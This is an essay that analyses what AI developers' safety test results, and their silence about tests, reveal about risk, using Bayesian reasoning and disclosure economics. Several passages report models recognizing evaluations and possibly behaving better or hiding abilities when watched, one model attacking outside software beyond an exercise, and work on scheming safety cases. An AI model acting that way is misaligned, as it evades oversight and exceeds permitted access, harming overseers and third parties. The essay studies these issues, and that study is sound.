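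Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to 2%. Similarly, a hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each builds on the last reply.

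Test conditions also differ from real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising because most users aren't attacking the model, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to compare. But a test that finds no failures sets no limit on failures in real use unless someone can justify treating the test as representative. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls for a justified population, a sampling procedure and a model of how often people meet the situations in the test.

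GPT-6 Astra did perfectly on one test and badly on another test of similar behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises in which the testers planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute used different simulated exercises, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on open-source software outside the exercise, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it.

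OpenAI wrote that the zero in its own test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The institute's result is also uncertain, because Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the testers didn't know how much this affected its actions.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, and may also hide what it can do. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.015%. Apollo still thought low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It had only three days to test the model, and at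 the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in about half of the samples.

More trials can't fix this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognizing every test and behaving well throughout. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.3, whether it contains a thousand runs or a million, and a reader who starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous can't go below about 7%. To go lower, the reader would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it is being watched.

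Testers may also fail to bring out what a cooperative model can do. They may word requests badly, give the model too little time or lack the tools that a determined user would build around it. A poor result then shows only what those testers got from the model, and someone else may get more.

### A laboratory trial that found no significant effect

Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because they test people as well as the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic,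 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only these figures might conclude that the models gave novices no help.

The trial was too small to show that. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. So it would have missed the effect 64% of the time, and, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms, it would have found nothing 95% of the time if there was no effect. The lack of a significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 for a doubling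 of the odds, and lowers a 50% belief in one to about 40%. (This ignores the fact that the group with the models did slightly worse, which is a little more evidence against an effect.)

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small hindrance and more than a doubling, but it makes very large average effects unlikely.

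Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst-case risk. It tested models from mid-2025, gave participants only four hours of training in using them, and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Ho and Berg had pointed out before the trial that laboratory studies may exaggerate a model's help by providing equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because volunteers have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

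### Safety cases and what developers claim

Since no single test is enough, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide this overall claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. For an AI model, the smaller claims might be that it can't give serious help with a weapon, that safeguards would block the help if it could, and that the developer would notice if the safeguards failed.

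Three independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds of danger by a factor of 5 would together cut them by a factor of 125, lowering a reader's estimated probability of danger from 20% to about 0.2%. If all three depend on the model behaving during tests as it normally would, they are not independent and the combined effect is smaller.

Google DeepMind produced a safety case arguing that a model was not capable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the safety case relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behavior and gave no argument for why such tests were enough. The review adds that engineers in older fields also use formal analysis, operating experience, design reasons, checks on the development process and independent assessment. The objection does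 not show that the model could scheme, but it does show that a developer could include much more evidence without claiming certainty.

In 2026, the large developers claimed less than proof of absence. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks from releasing it "remain low given our current mitigations". In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and acknowledged that this judgment was uncertain.

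Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, explains the reasoning in more detail. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It treated the model as capable of this, applied protections such as real-time filters, and called the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". It also judged that Opus 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic supported that judgment with automated tests and a comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which it considered stronger in this area.

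In its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of Anthropic's tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy. Comparing a model with a stronger one in this way saves work, but an error in judging the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI said it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. A developer can make that claim about a model it knows would be dangerous without safeguards, so readers need evidence of how well the safeguards work.

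A company can support these claims, at least partly, and a reader can notice when one is missing. What a missing claim means depends on the company's habits. Anthropic writes that it may leave out costly work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. If the card for such a model contains no uplift trial, the reader has little reason to suspect that one went badly.

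### How much a missing test can matter

The 300-trial example shows how the strength of a test limits what silence about it can mean. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that without the flaw it would never fail. Let s be the chance that the developer would run the test and publish the result if it was clean, and let c be the chance that a flawed model would pass. If the developer never publishes a failed test, the likelihood ratio of silence for the flaw is

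(1 − sc) / (1 − s)

A flawed model that fails 1% of the time has c = 0.049, and one that fails 0.01% of the time has c = 0.970. The reader's belief in the flaw after silence would then be:

| Chance of running the test and publishing a clean result (s) | If a flawed model fails 1% of the time | If a flawed model fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 32.8% | 20.5% |
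| 90% | 70.5% | 24.0% |

A missing test can be alarming evidence about a common flaw but almost no evidence about a rare one. If the developer were equally likely to publish a clean run and a failed one, silence would leave the reader's estimate at 20% in every row.

The work a test requires affects s. Sending 300 requests to a model and grading the answers automatically takes little effort, so a developer that usually reports such tests would probably have run this one. A trial like Hong and colleagues' takes a laboratory, 153 volunteers and eight weeks. If a reader thought there was a 5% chance that a developer would run one and publish a result showing no significant effect, silence would raise the reader's belief that the model doubles a novice's odds of success from 20% to only 20.3%.

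## Why silence from an interested party is usually bad news

A missing test result is worrying only if the developer would probably have published a good result and withheld a bad one. People often make this assumption about interested parties. When someone accuses a partner of an affair and the partner says nothing, most people take the silence as an admission, because they expect a faithful partner to deny it.

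### A model of the silent source

Young, Madsen and Yousefi use the affair as an example in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (2023), which sets out a model of what a listener can infer when somebody doesn't answer. In their account, a source often stays silent because what it would like to say is false and lying is costly. The listener has to judge four things:

- Direction of bias: whether the source wants people to believe the claim or to disbelieve it.
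- Strength of bias: how far the source would put that wish ahead of honesty.
- Pressure to be accurate: how much a false statement would cost the source, for example in lost trust or fines.
- Expertise: whether the source knows if the claim is true.

In the model, a source with little bias says what it believes. A strongly biased source tells the truth when the truth suits it. Otherwise, it lies if the pressure to be accurate is low and says nothing if the pressure is high. A source may also be silent innocently, because it doesn't know the answer.

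Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance, knows that the source wants people to believe it, and thinks there is an 80% chance that this bias is strong. Applying the model's rules gives these figures:

| Chance that the source knows the answer | Chance that the pressure to be accurate is high | Chance of silence if the claim is true | Chance of silence if it is false | Belief in the claim after silence |
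|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 17% | 68% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 7% | 20% | 26% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 80% | 46% |

An expert under pressure is four times as likely to stay silent if the claim is false as if it is true, so silence lowers the listener's belief in the claim from 50% to 20%. With less pressure, silence is rarer because a source with bad news will usually lie. If the source probably doesn't know the answer, silence is common whether or not the claim is true, so the listener learns little from it.

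To find out whether people reason like this, Young and colleagues showed 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. Senior economic officials were privately sharing an expert report on the reforms' results. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament who didn't work on finance. The question came up either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street, from a journalist. It was about whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would have liked to confirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which the politician would have liked to deny.

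Participants then rated what a listener should believe. Silence about an improvement made them think the improvement was less likely, and silence about the debt made them think the debt was more likely to have grown. Both effects were stronger when the politician was the minister and when the question came up in Parliament. A separate group of 49 people estimated each politician's bias, expertise and pressure to be accurate, and the researchers put those estimates into the model. Its predictions explained 98% of the variance in the average ratings, but there were only eight averages, and the fit doesn't show how well the model would predict one person's answer.

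Another study, set in an office, only partly matched the model. A programming error ejected participants at random, which left 939 ratings instead of the expected 1,696. Participants judged whether a worker named Carl had committed some misdemeanor, given that his colleague Keith had said nothing when asked about it. When Keith was Carl's friend, the ratings followed the model. When Keith was Carl's enemy, participants thought Carl less likely to be guilty, as expected, but the effect was larger when Keith rarely saw Carl at work and when the question came up at a party, while the model predicts a smaller effect in both cases.

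The researchers suspect that participants expected Keith to be loyal to a colleague, even one he disliked. They haven't found a version of the model that reproduces the result. Employees of AI companies may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to what they want outsiders to believe, so the model probably fits a company's official silence better than an individual employee's.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

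A source that expects listeners to reason this way may decide to speak up after all. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay more the higher they think it is. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would estimate the average, 3, and a seller with a 5 would gain by proving it. Once buyers expect sellers with a 5 to do so, silence means 4 at most. The estimate after silence falls to 2.5, and a seller with a 4 now loses by staying quiet. The same thing happens at each lower number:

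| Sellers who are still silent | Buyers' estimate after silence | Seller who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

(A seller with a 4 would gain by disclosing at the start, but going one number at a time gives the same result.) Economists call this process unraveling. When it is complete, every seller whose quality is above the worst discloses it, and buyers correctly assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

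Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". A promise of at least six means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again and so has the most to gain by misleading people.

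Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide data but can't misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In his model, if the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favorable results, and the buyer assumes that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. By the same reasoning, if readers know that a developer ran ten comparable tests and published results for only four in its system card, they should assume that the other six went no better than the worst of those four. In practice, readers seldom know how many tests the developer ran.

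Unraveling depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must be able to check what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to make and hard to test. Disclosure must also be free. The seller must know the quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows it. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Buyers must also be skeptical. If they give silent sellers the benefit of the doubt, low-quality sellers do better by staying silent.

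When one of these assumptions fails, unraveling can stop partway. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Buyers can't tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no result, so the seller with the bad result can stay silent and get a higher price than the product is worth.

### People are too trusting of silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling with a laboratory game. The rules guaranteed that disclosure was truthful and free and that everyone knew the sender was informed, so only the players' reasoning could stop unraveling. In the main sessions, 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in changing pairs, for a total of 7,290 pairings.

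In each pairing, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. According to the theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers who see no report should guess 1.

| Secret number | How often senders reported it | Share of all silences |
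|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 51% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% |

I calculated the last column from the counts that Jin and colleagues give for each number. Silence was bad news, since more than four in five silent senders had a 1 or a 2. But about 6% had a 4 or a 5, even though reporting it was free and would have benefited them. Someone who took every silence to mean a 1 would have been wrong about half the time, even though the game gave senders no reason to stay quiet other than a low number.

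Receivers made the opposite mistake and guessed too high after silence. In sessions without feedback, their average guess was 2.24 when players kept the same role throughout and 2.28 when roles changed. The true averages were 1.73 and 1.80. With feedback after every round, receivers guessed 1.90 on average, compared with a true average of 1.68.

An error of half a point was enough to make hiding a 2 worthwhile for senders, because receivers guessed slightly higher after silence than after an honest report. Senders seem to have understood this. Those who kept the same role estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. In sessions where people played both roles, they were still, on average, shrewd as senders and too trusting as receivers.

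When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for a final task, receivers still lost about the same percentage of what they could have earned. Showing players how often senders had reported each number didn't significantly change their guesses either. But receivers improved greatly when they learned the number after every round. In the last 15 rounds of those sessions, they guessed 1.50 after silence, and the true average was 1.46.

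### Films and restaurant kitchens

Businesses outside the laboratory also disclose less than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues mention universities that publicized only the rankings in which they did well, and grocery products that had no nutrition information until the law required it.

Film studios are a closer parallel to a company that withholds test results. They withhold about one film in ten from critics before release, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics took 10% to 30% more at the American box office than comparable films. They note in a companion paper that withheld films tend to be below average in quality. Audiences also showed signs of disappointment afterwards, which suggests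 that some viewers didn't realize what the lack of reviews meant. However, studios choose which films to withhold, so the withheld films may have sold well anyway.

Restaurant hygiene grades show that the best performers can also stay silent. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced grades from A to D and let restaurants decide whether to publish them. Inspections were still mandatory, according to an American Economic Association summary, so customers had good reason to think every restaurant had a result to share. Yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a grade online.

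As expected, restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grades. But among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the most likely explanation includes countersignaling, in which a business with a strong reputation shows its confidence by not advertising. Customers should therefore consider what they already know about a restaurant before treating a missing grade as a bad one.

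### Missing reassurance and missing alarm

A reassuring finding about its models' safety helps an AI company win customers and argue against stricter regulation, while an alarming one may drive customers away and attract regulators' attention. A company with both kinds of finding will usually be more willing to publish the reassuring one.

This makes the absence of a reassuring finding stronger evidence than the absence of an alarming one. In the earlier example, the developer would publish a reassuring finding 70% of the time and an alarming one 20% of the time. Seeing no publication raised the chance that a completed study was alarming from 33% to 57%, and almost all of that increase came from the absence of a reassuring finding.

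Suppose the reader knows that the developer completed the study. The reader first checks for a reassuring publication and finds none. That was certain if the result was alarming and had a 30% chance if it was reassuring, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3. The reader then checks for an alarming publication and finds none. That had an 80% chance if the result was alarming and was certain if it was reassuring, so the ratio is 0.8. Together, the two findings multiply the odds that the result was alarming by about 2.7.

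If a company has never reported a dangerous result, that is weak evidence of safety, because it would probably not have reported one. It is stronger evidence of a problem if the company hasn't published a good result on a test that its competitors routinely report, provided that it ran the test.

Outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a particular safety test, as with GPT-5.4 Pro. The buyer in Milgrom's model knows that the salesman has the data, so he has good reason to be extremely skeptical when the salesman withholds it. Someone who is equally skeptical of a developer that may never have run the test can infer bad results when there are no results at all. They may still have reason to object that the developer should have run the test, but that is different from accusing it of hiding bad results.

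A developer under little pressure to be accurate has an alternative to publishing bad results or saying nothing. It can offer a general assurance that outsiders can't verify, as DeepSeek and an adviser to xAI did. A reader who wants to know the results should treat such an assurance almost as if it were silence.

Skepticism is also harder to learn with AI developers than in the laboratory game. Receivers in that game improved when they found out after every round what silent senders had been hiding. The public rarely finds out what a silent AI developer knew, and when it does, it may be a year later. People who are too trusting of silence, or too suspicious of it, can stay wrong for a long time.

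If unraveling worked for AI safety tests, nearly every developer with a decent result would publish it, and silence would be rare. But SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese releases it checked. Whether the developers skipped the tests or had reasons not to publish, their customers evidently didn't punish silence enough to force disclosure.

Silence that common can't reveal much about any one release. By Bayes' rule,

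P(H | silence) ≤ P(H) / P(silence)

because the probability of being silent when the claim H is true can't be more than 1. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a typical Chinese release in the count has an alarming finding behind it. About 95% of the releases had no disclosure, so after silence the reader's estimate can't go above 0.20 divided by 0.95, or 21%. If only a tenth of releases were silent, as with films that studios keep from critics, the formula would set no limit below 100%.

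A reader has to compare a silent developer with others in a similar position. xAI had promised openness, and its main American competitors had already described some of their tests, so its silence about Grok 4 in July 2025 was more informative than another undocumented release from a developer that seldom publishes anything.

### Whether danger is good advertising

The argument so far assumes that AI companies want people to think their models are safe. Yet some companies publish alarming findings about their own models. Examples include xAI's virology scores for Grok 4, OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra for hacking, and Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Claude Opus 4 could help people build weapons.

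Critics reply that warning about a model's dangers also advertises its abilities. If a company announces that its model could help attack well-defended computer systems, customers learn that the model is very good with computers. Companies have faced this complaint since at least February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

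A company might also publish bad news because its own safety framework requires it, or because it expects outside testers to report the problem anyway. Or it may want a reputation for honesty, which would make people more likely to believe its good news. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, and a company can have several at once.

The examples also can't show how often companies publish alarming findings, because readers can't count the ones companies withhold. Three published findings might be three out of four or three out of a hundred. The examples do prove that companies sometimes publish bad news.

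If a company preferred to publish alarming findings, its silence would be good news. In the table, the reader's starting estimate stays at one in three and only the developer's habits change.

| What the developer prefers to publish | Chance of publishing a reassuring finding | Chance of publishing an alarming finding | Chance, after silence, that the finding was alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring findings | 70% | 20% | 57% |
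| No preference | 45% | 45% | 33% |
| Alarming findings | 20% | 70% | 16% |

When the motive is reversed and a developer prefers to report alarming findings, missing alarm is stronger evidence than missing reassurance. Missing alarm multiplies the odds that the finding was alarming by 0.3, while missing reassurance multiplies them by only 1.25. A developer that likes to boast of dangerous abilities and says nothing about them has probably found that its model lacks them. Participants in Young and colleagues' tax study also judged silence by motive. When the politician had a reason to deny the claim, they took silence as a sign that it was true.

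A reader who is unsure of the motive can average over the possibilities. Suppose the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer prefers to publish reassuring findings and a 20% chance that it prefers alarming ones. The chance of silence is then 70% if the finding was alarming and 40% if it was reassuring. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.75, and after silence the reader puts the chance of an alarming finding at 47% instead of 57%. Silence is still bad news, but a fairly small doubt about the motive makes it considerably weaker evidence.

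The critics' argument is much more convincing for some findings than for others. High scores on tests of hacking or biology can impress customers, because the same skills have legitimate uses. But a company would probably not attract customers by announcing that its safeguards are easy to defeat, or that its model attacks systems it was told to leave alone. OpenAI's announcement about Astra fits this pattern, since it paired a dangerous ability with an assurance about the safeguards.

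OpenAI has also published evidence of bad behavior, and it deserves some credit for reporting how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden shortcut in its hacking tests. But it reported that figure beside a score of zero for the new model, Astra, so the comparison also made Astra look better. An equally bad result for Astra would have been a stronger test of the company's willingness to publish.

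What a company's silence suggests therefore depends on which result is missing. If a company that usually publicizes its models' abilities doesn't report a score on a hacking benchmark, the score may have been disappointingly low, so the silence is only weak evidence of danger. But suppose the company reports that score and leaves out any test of whether its safeguards stop attackers. A good result would have helped it sell the model, so if it ran such a test, the more likely explanation is that the safeguards did badly.

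## Why AI companies leave safety work unpublished

A safety team may finish a study in the week before a launch, use the results to fix the product and never find time to write them up. To outsiders, this looks the same as burying a bad result. A disclosure friction is anything that keeps a party from publishing information that others could verify, such as a lack of time or money, hazard, a legal duty or having nothing to report. Silence is weaker evidence of bad news if the friction would have stopped publication whatever the study found, and stronger evidence if the friction operates only when the result is bad.

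Suppose an outsider knows that a developer finished a study. Let r be the chance that the developer would publish a reassuring finding, and a the chance that it would publish an alarming one. For the claim that the finding was alarming, silence has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − a) / (1 − r)

With the earlier figures of 70% and 20%, this is about 2.7. Now suppose the team has time to write up only some of what it would otherwise have published, and that the lack of time affects good and bad results equally.

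| Share of write-ups the team has time for | Chance of publishing a reassuring finding | Chance of publishing an alarming finding | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that the finding was alarming, starting from one in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 20% | 2.67 | 57% |
| Half | 35% | 10% | 1.38 | 41% |
| One in ten | 7% | 2% | 1.05 | 35% |

The team in the last row is still 3.5 times as likely to publish good news as bad. But it publishes so little that the reader's estimate hardly changes when it publishes nothing.

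### Which reasons depend on the result

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists more than a dozen possible reasons for keeping safety work private. Several are unrelated to whether the results are favorable. Writing a paper takes a lot of effort, and teams under pressure may prioritize using a result internally over publishing it. Much safety work is also routine engineering that the researchers consider too minor to write up.

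Competition seems to be another such reason. Safety methods often make a model more useful. A company that learns how to stop its model from gaming tests of its code, for instance, has improved its product and may not want competitors to copy the method. Research into a model's internal workings can also give other developers ideas for building stronger systems. The essay also mentions what the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment", the worry that papers about AI systems misbehaving may end up in the training data of later systems and teach them to misbehave. According to the essay, this risk probably doesn't outweigh the benefits of publishing.

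Other reasons apply only to bad news. A company that worries about its image may be reluctant to publish a problem it hasn't solved, or one whose remedy is too expensive to use, since people might ask why it isn't using the remedy. Fear of lawsuits can also keep bad news private, and sometimes good news too. Jin and colleagues cite a model by Marinovic and Varas in which a drug company stays silent about health risks because it might be sued, and this may crowd out its positive disclosures.

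Withholding safety work because it would be dangerous to publish is harder to classify, since the decision can be responsible and still depend on the result. If red-teamers find a way around the safeguards of a model already on sale, they should keep the method private, because publishing it would help attackers. If they find no way around the safeguards, they have nothing dangerous to withhold. Silence under this policy therefore suggests that the safeguards failed, even though nobody is trying to protect the company's image. A developer can avoid most of this problem by reporting how often attacks succeeded without describing how they worked.

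Competition can also lead a company to withhold good results, because a method that works is usually more worth protecting from competitors than one that failed. If a company publishes nothing about a research project on new safety methods, the project may therefore have gone well. This applies much less to tests of a finished model, since a company can announce a good score without explaining how it made the model safe.

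A company may withhold even a good result. Jin and colleagues describe an argument by Grubb that publishing favorable information today makes silence harder to explain when a later result is bad. For example, if a developer reports a laboratory trial for one model, readers have a reason to ask about the next model.

### When disclosure costs something

Economists have worked out how much these frictions should change what people infer from silence. They start from unraveling, in which sellers with good products disclose their quality until only the worst stay silent. In the early 1980s, Jovanovic and Verrecchia each added a fixed cost of disclosure. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general equation for the result, which becomes very simple if a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

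The seller knows the quality x and can prove it, but doing so costs c. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If only sellers above some threshold T disclose, the silent ones are spread evenly between 0 and T, so buyers pay them T/2. A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, only sellers with a quality above 0.2 disclose. A seller with a quality of 0.15 would keep 0.05 after paying to prove it, but would get 0.1 by staying silent. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

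A small disclosure cost therefore stops unraveling, but buyers should still take silence as a sign of low quality. If disclosure costs 0.1, they should value a silent seller at 0.1, far below the overall average of 0.5, whereas if it costs 0.4, they should value a silent seller at 0.4, not much below average.

The cost in this model is the cost of publishing a result that the seller already has. For AI developers, this is often much lower than the cost of getting the result. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' is expensive to run, but a developer that had finished one could report the main figures in a paragraph. If readers know that the trial took place, its expense is a poor excuse for not reporting the outcome. Hazard, competition and legal risk can add much more to the cost of publishing than the writing does.

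Smith notes that people often criticize the model for assuming that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on quality. He adds that a company has two reasons to publish good news that would discourage competitors, as proof of low production costs might, but has a reason to stay quiet if the news would help competitors or draw them into the market. By this reasoning, competition explains silence about a new safety technique much better than silence about a model's score on a safety test.

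### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985) proposed a different obstacle, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed. In their model, disclosure is free, but the seller may have no result and no way to prove it has none. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, writes that investors therefore give silence some "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news exploit.

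With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller with no result is worth 0.5 on average, and a seller hiding a result below the threshold T is worth T/2. The price of silence is the average of these, weighted by how many sellers of each kind are silent. A seller at the threshold must again do equally well either way, and since disclosure is free, that price must equal T:

T = [q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × T × T/2] / [q + (1 − q) × T]

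Solving for T gives

T = √q / (1 + √q)

The overall chance of silence turns out to be √q, and the share of silent sellers who have no result is also √q.

| Chance that a seller has no result (q) | Threshold, and buyers' estimate after silence | Share of all sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
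| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when only one seller in ten has no result, sellers with results below 0.24 benefit from hiding them. Buyers should be skeptical of silence in every row, because their estimate for a silent seller is always below the average of 0.5, but they should assume the worst only as q, the share of sellers with no result, approaches zero.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 95% of the Chinese releases it counted, which matches the top row. If that row described the Chinese developers, they would have had no result for about 90% of their releases, and they would be withholding a result for only 5% of the releases without a disclosure. But the fixed-cost model produces the same rate of nondisclosure if the cost is about 0.47, and then developers would be withholding a result for every release without a disclosure. Buyers should estimate nearly the same quality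 for these releases in either case, 0.49 in the first model and 0.47 in the fixed-cost model.

Smith suggests that the uninformed-seller model suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders don't know. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a company must know something about its own earnings. In AI, a leading developer probably has scores on standard benchmarks by the time it releases a model, so q, the probability that it has no results, is low for those benchmarks. That probability is much higher for a large trial with human volunteers.

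The value of q also changes over time. Jiang notes that as an announcement date approaches, investors become more confident that managers have information, and managers become more likely to disclose bad news.

### Random costs

The two models seem to describe different problems, but Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that both are special cases of one theory. Each seller privately draws a cost of disclosure as well as a quality. If every seller draws the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, because having nothing to disclose is equivalent to facing an infinite cost of disclosing it. A seller discloses when x − c is at least the price of silence, P, so

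P = average quality of the sellers for whom x < P + c

The theory also covers cases where only some sellers face a disclosure cost. Suppose half of sellers can disclose for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4. If quality is evenly spread, the equation gives P = 0.28. Sellers who can disclose for free publish if their quality is above 0.28, while those facing the cost publish only if it is above 0.68. About 48% of sellers stay silent, compared with 40% if everyone faced the average cost of 0.2. Bertomeu and colleagues prove more generally that when frictions are low, or quality is very uncertain, more uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure.

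In this example, a seller with a quality of 0.3 may publish while one with 0.65 stays silent. Readers who don't know each company's costs can therefore be wrong to assume that a silent company did worse than one that published. Silent sellers are still worse on average than those that publish.

Bertomeu and colleagues tested the theory on company managers' earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with a single fixed cost can't explain. They estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Investors soon learn these companies' earnings anyway, so the data don't show how large the costs are for AI developers. But the theory fits the earlier observation that AI companies publish some alarming findings and leave out tests that may have gone well.

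Publishing safety work can leave a company better off, for instance if it would face a penalty for staying silent. The harm from publishing can also depend on the result. If only bad results hurt a company's public image, its silence is a worse sign than it would be if publishing did the same harm whatever the result. Silence is a better sign if publishing weakens the company's competitive position mainly when its methods work.

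### Choosing not to test

The discussion so far has assumed that sellers don't choose whether they have a result. But a company that fears what a test might reveal can decide not to run it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller declines to test only if the law makes it disclose whatever it learns.

Suppose buyers think a silent seller hasn't tested its product, so they pay the average of 0.5. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller can test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half the time it gets 0.75 on average, and otherwise it gets 0.5, so it expects 0.625. It therefore gains from testing if the test costs less than 0.125. Buyers can work this out, so they stop assuming that a silent seller hasn't tested. If tests are free, they start to suspect that it is hiding a failure, and unraveling pushes the seller to test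 and disclose.

A perfectly enforced duty to publish removes this pressure. Any seller that tested would have published, so a silent seller must not have tested, and buyers can safely pay it the average. A seller that tested would also receive 0.5 on average, but it would bear the cost of the test and risk having to publish a terrible result, so it does better by not testing. Jin and colleagues say that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand to see it.

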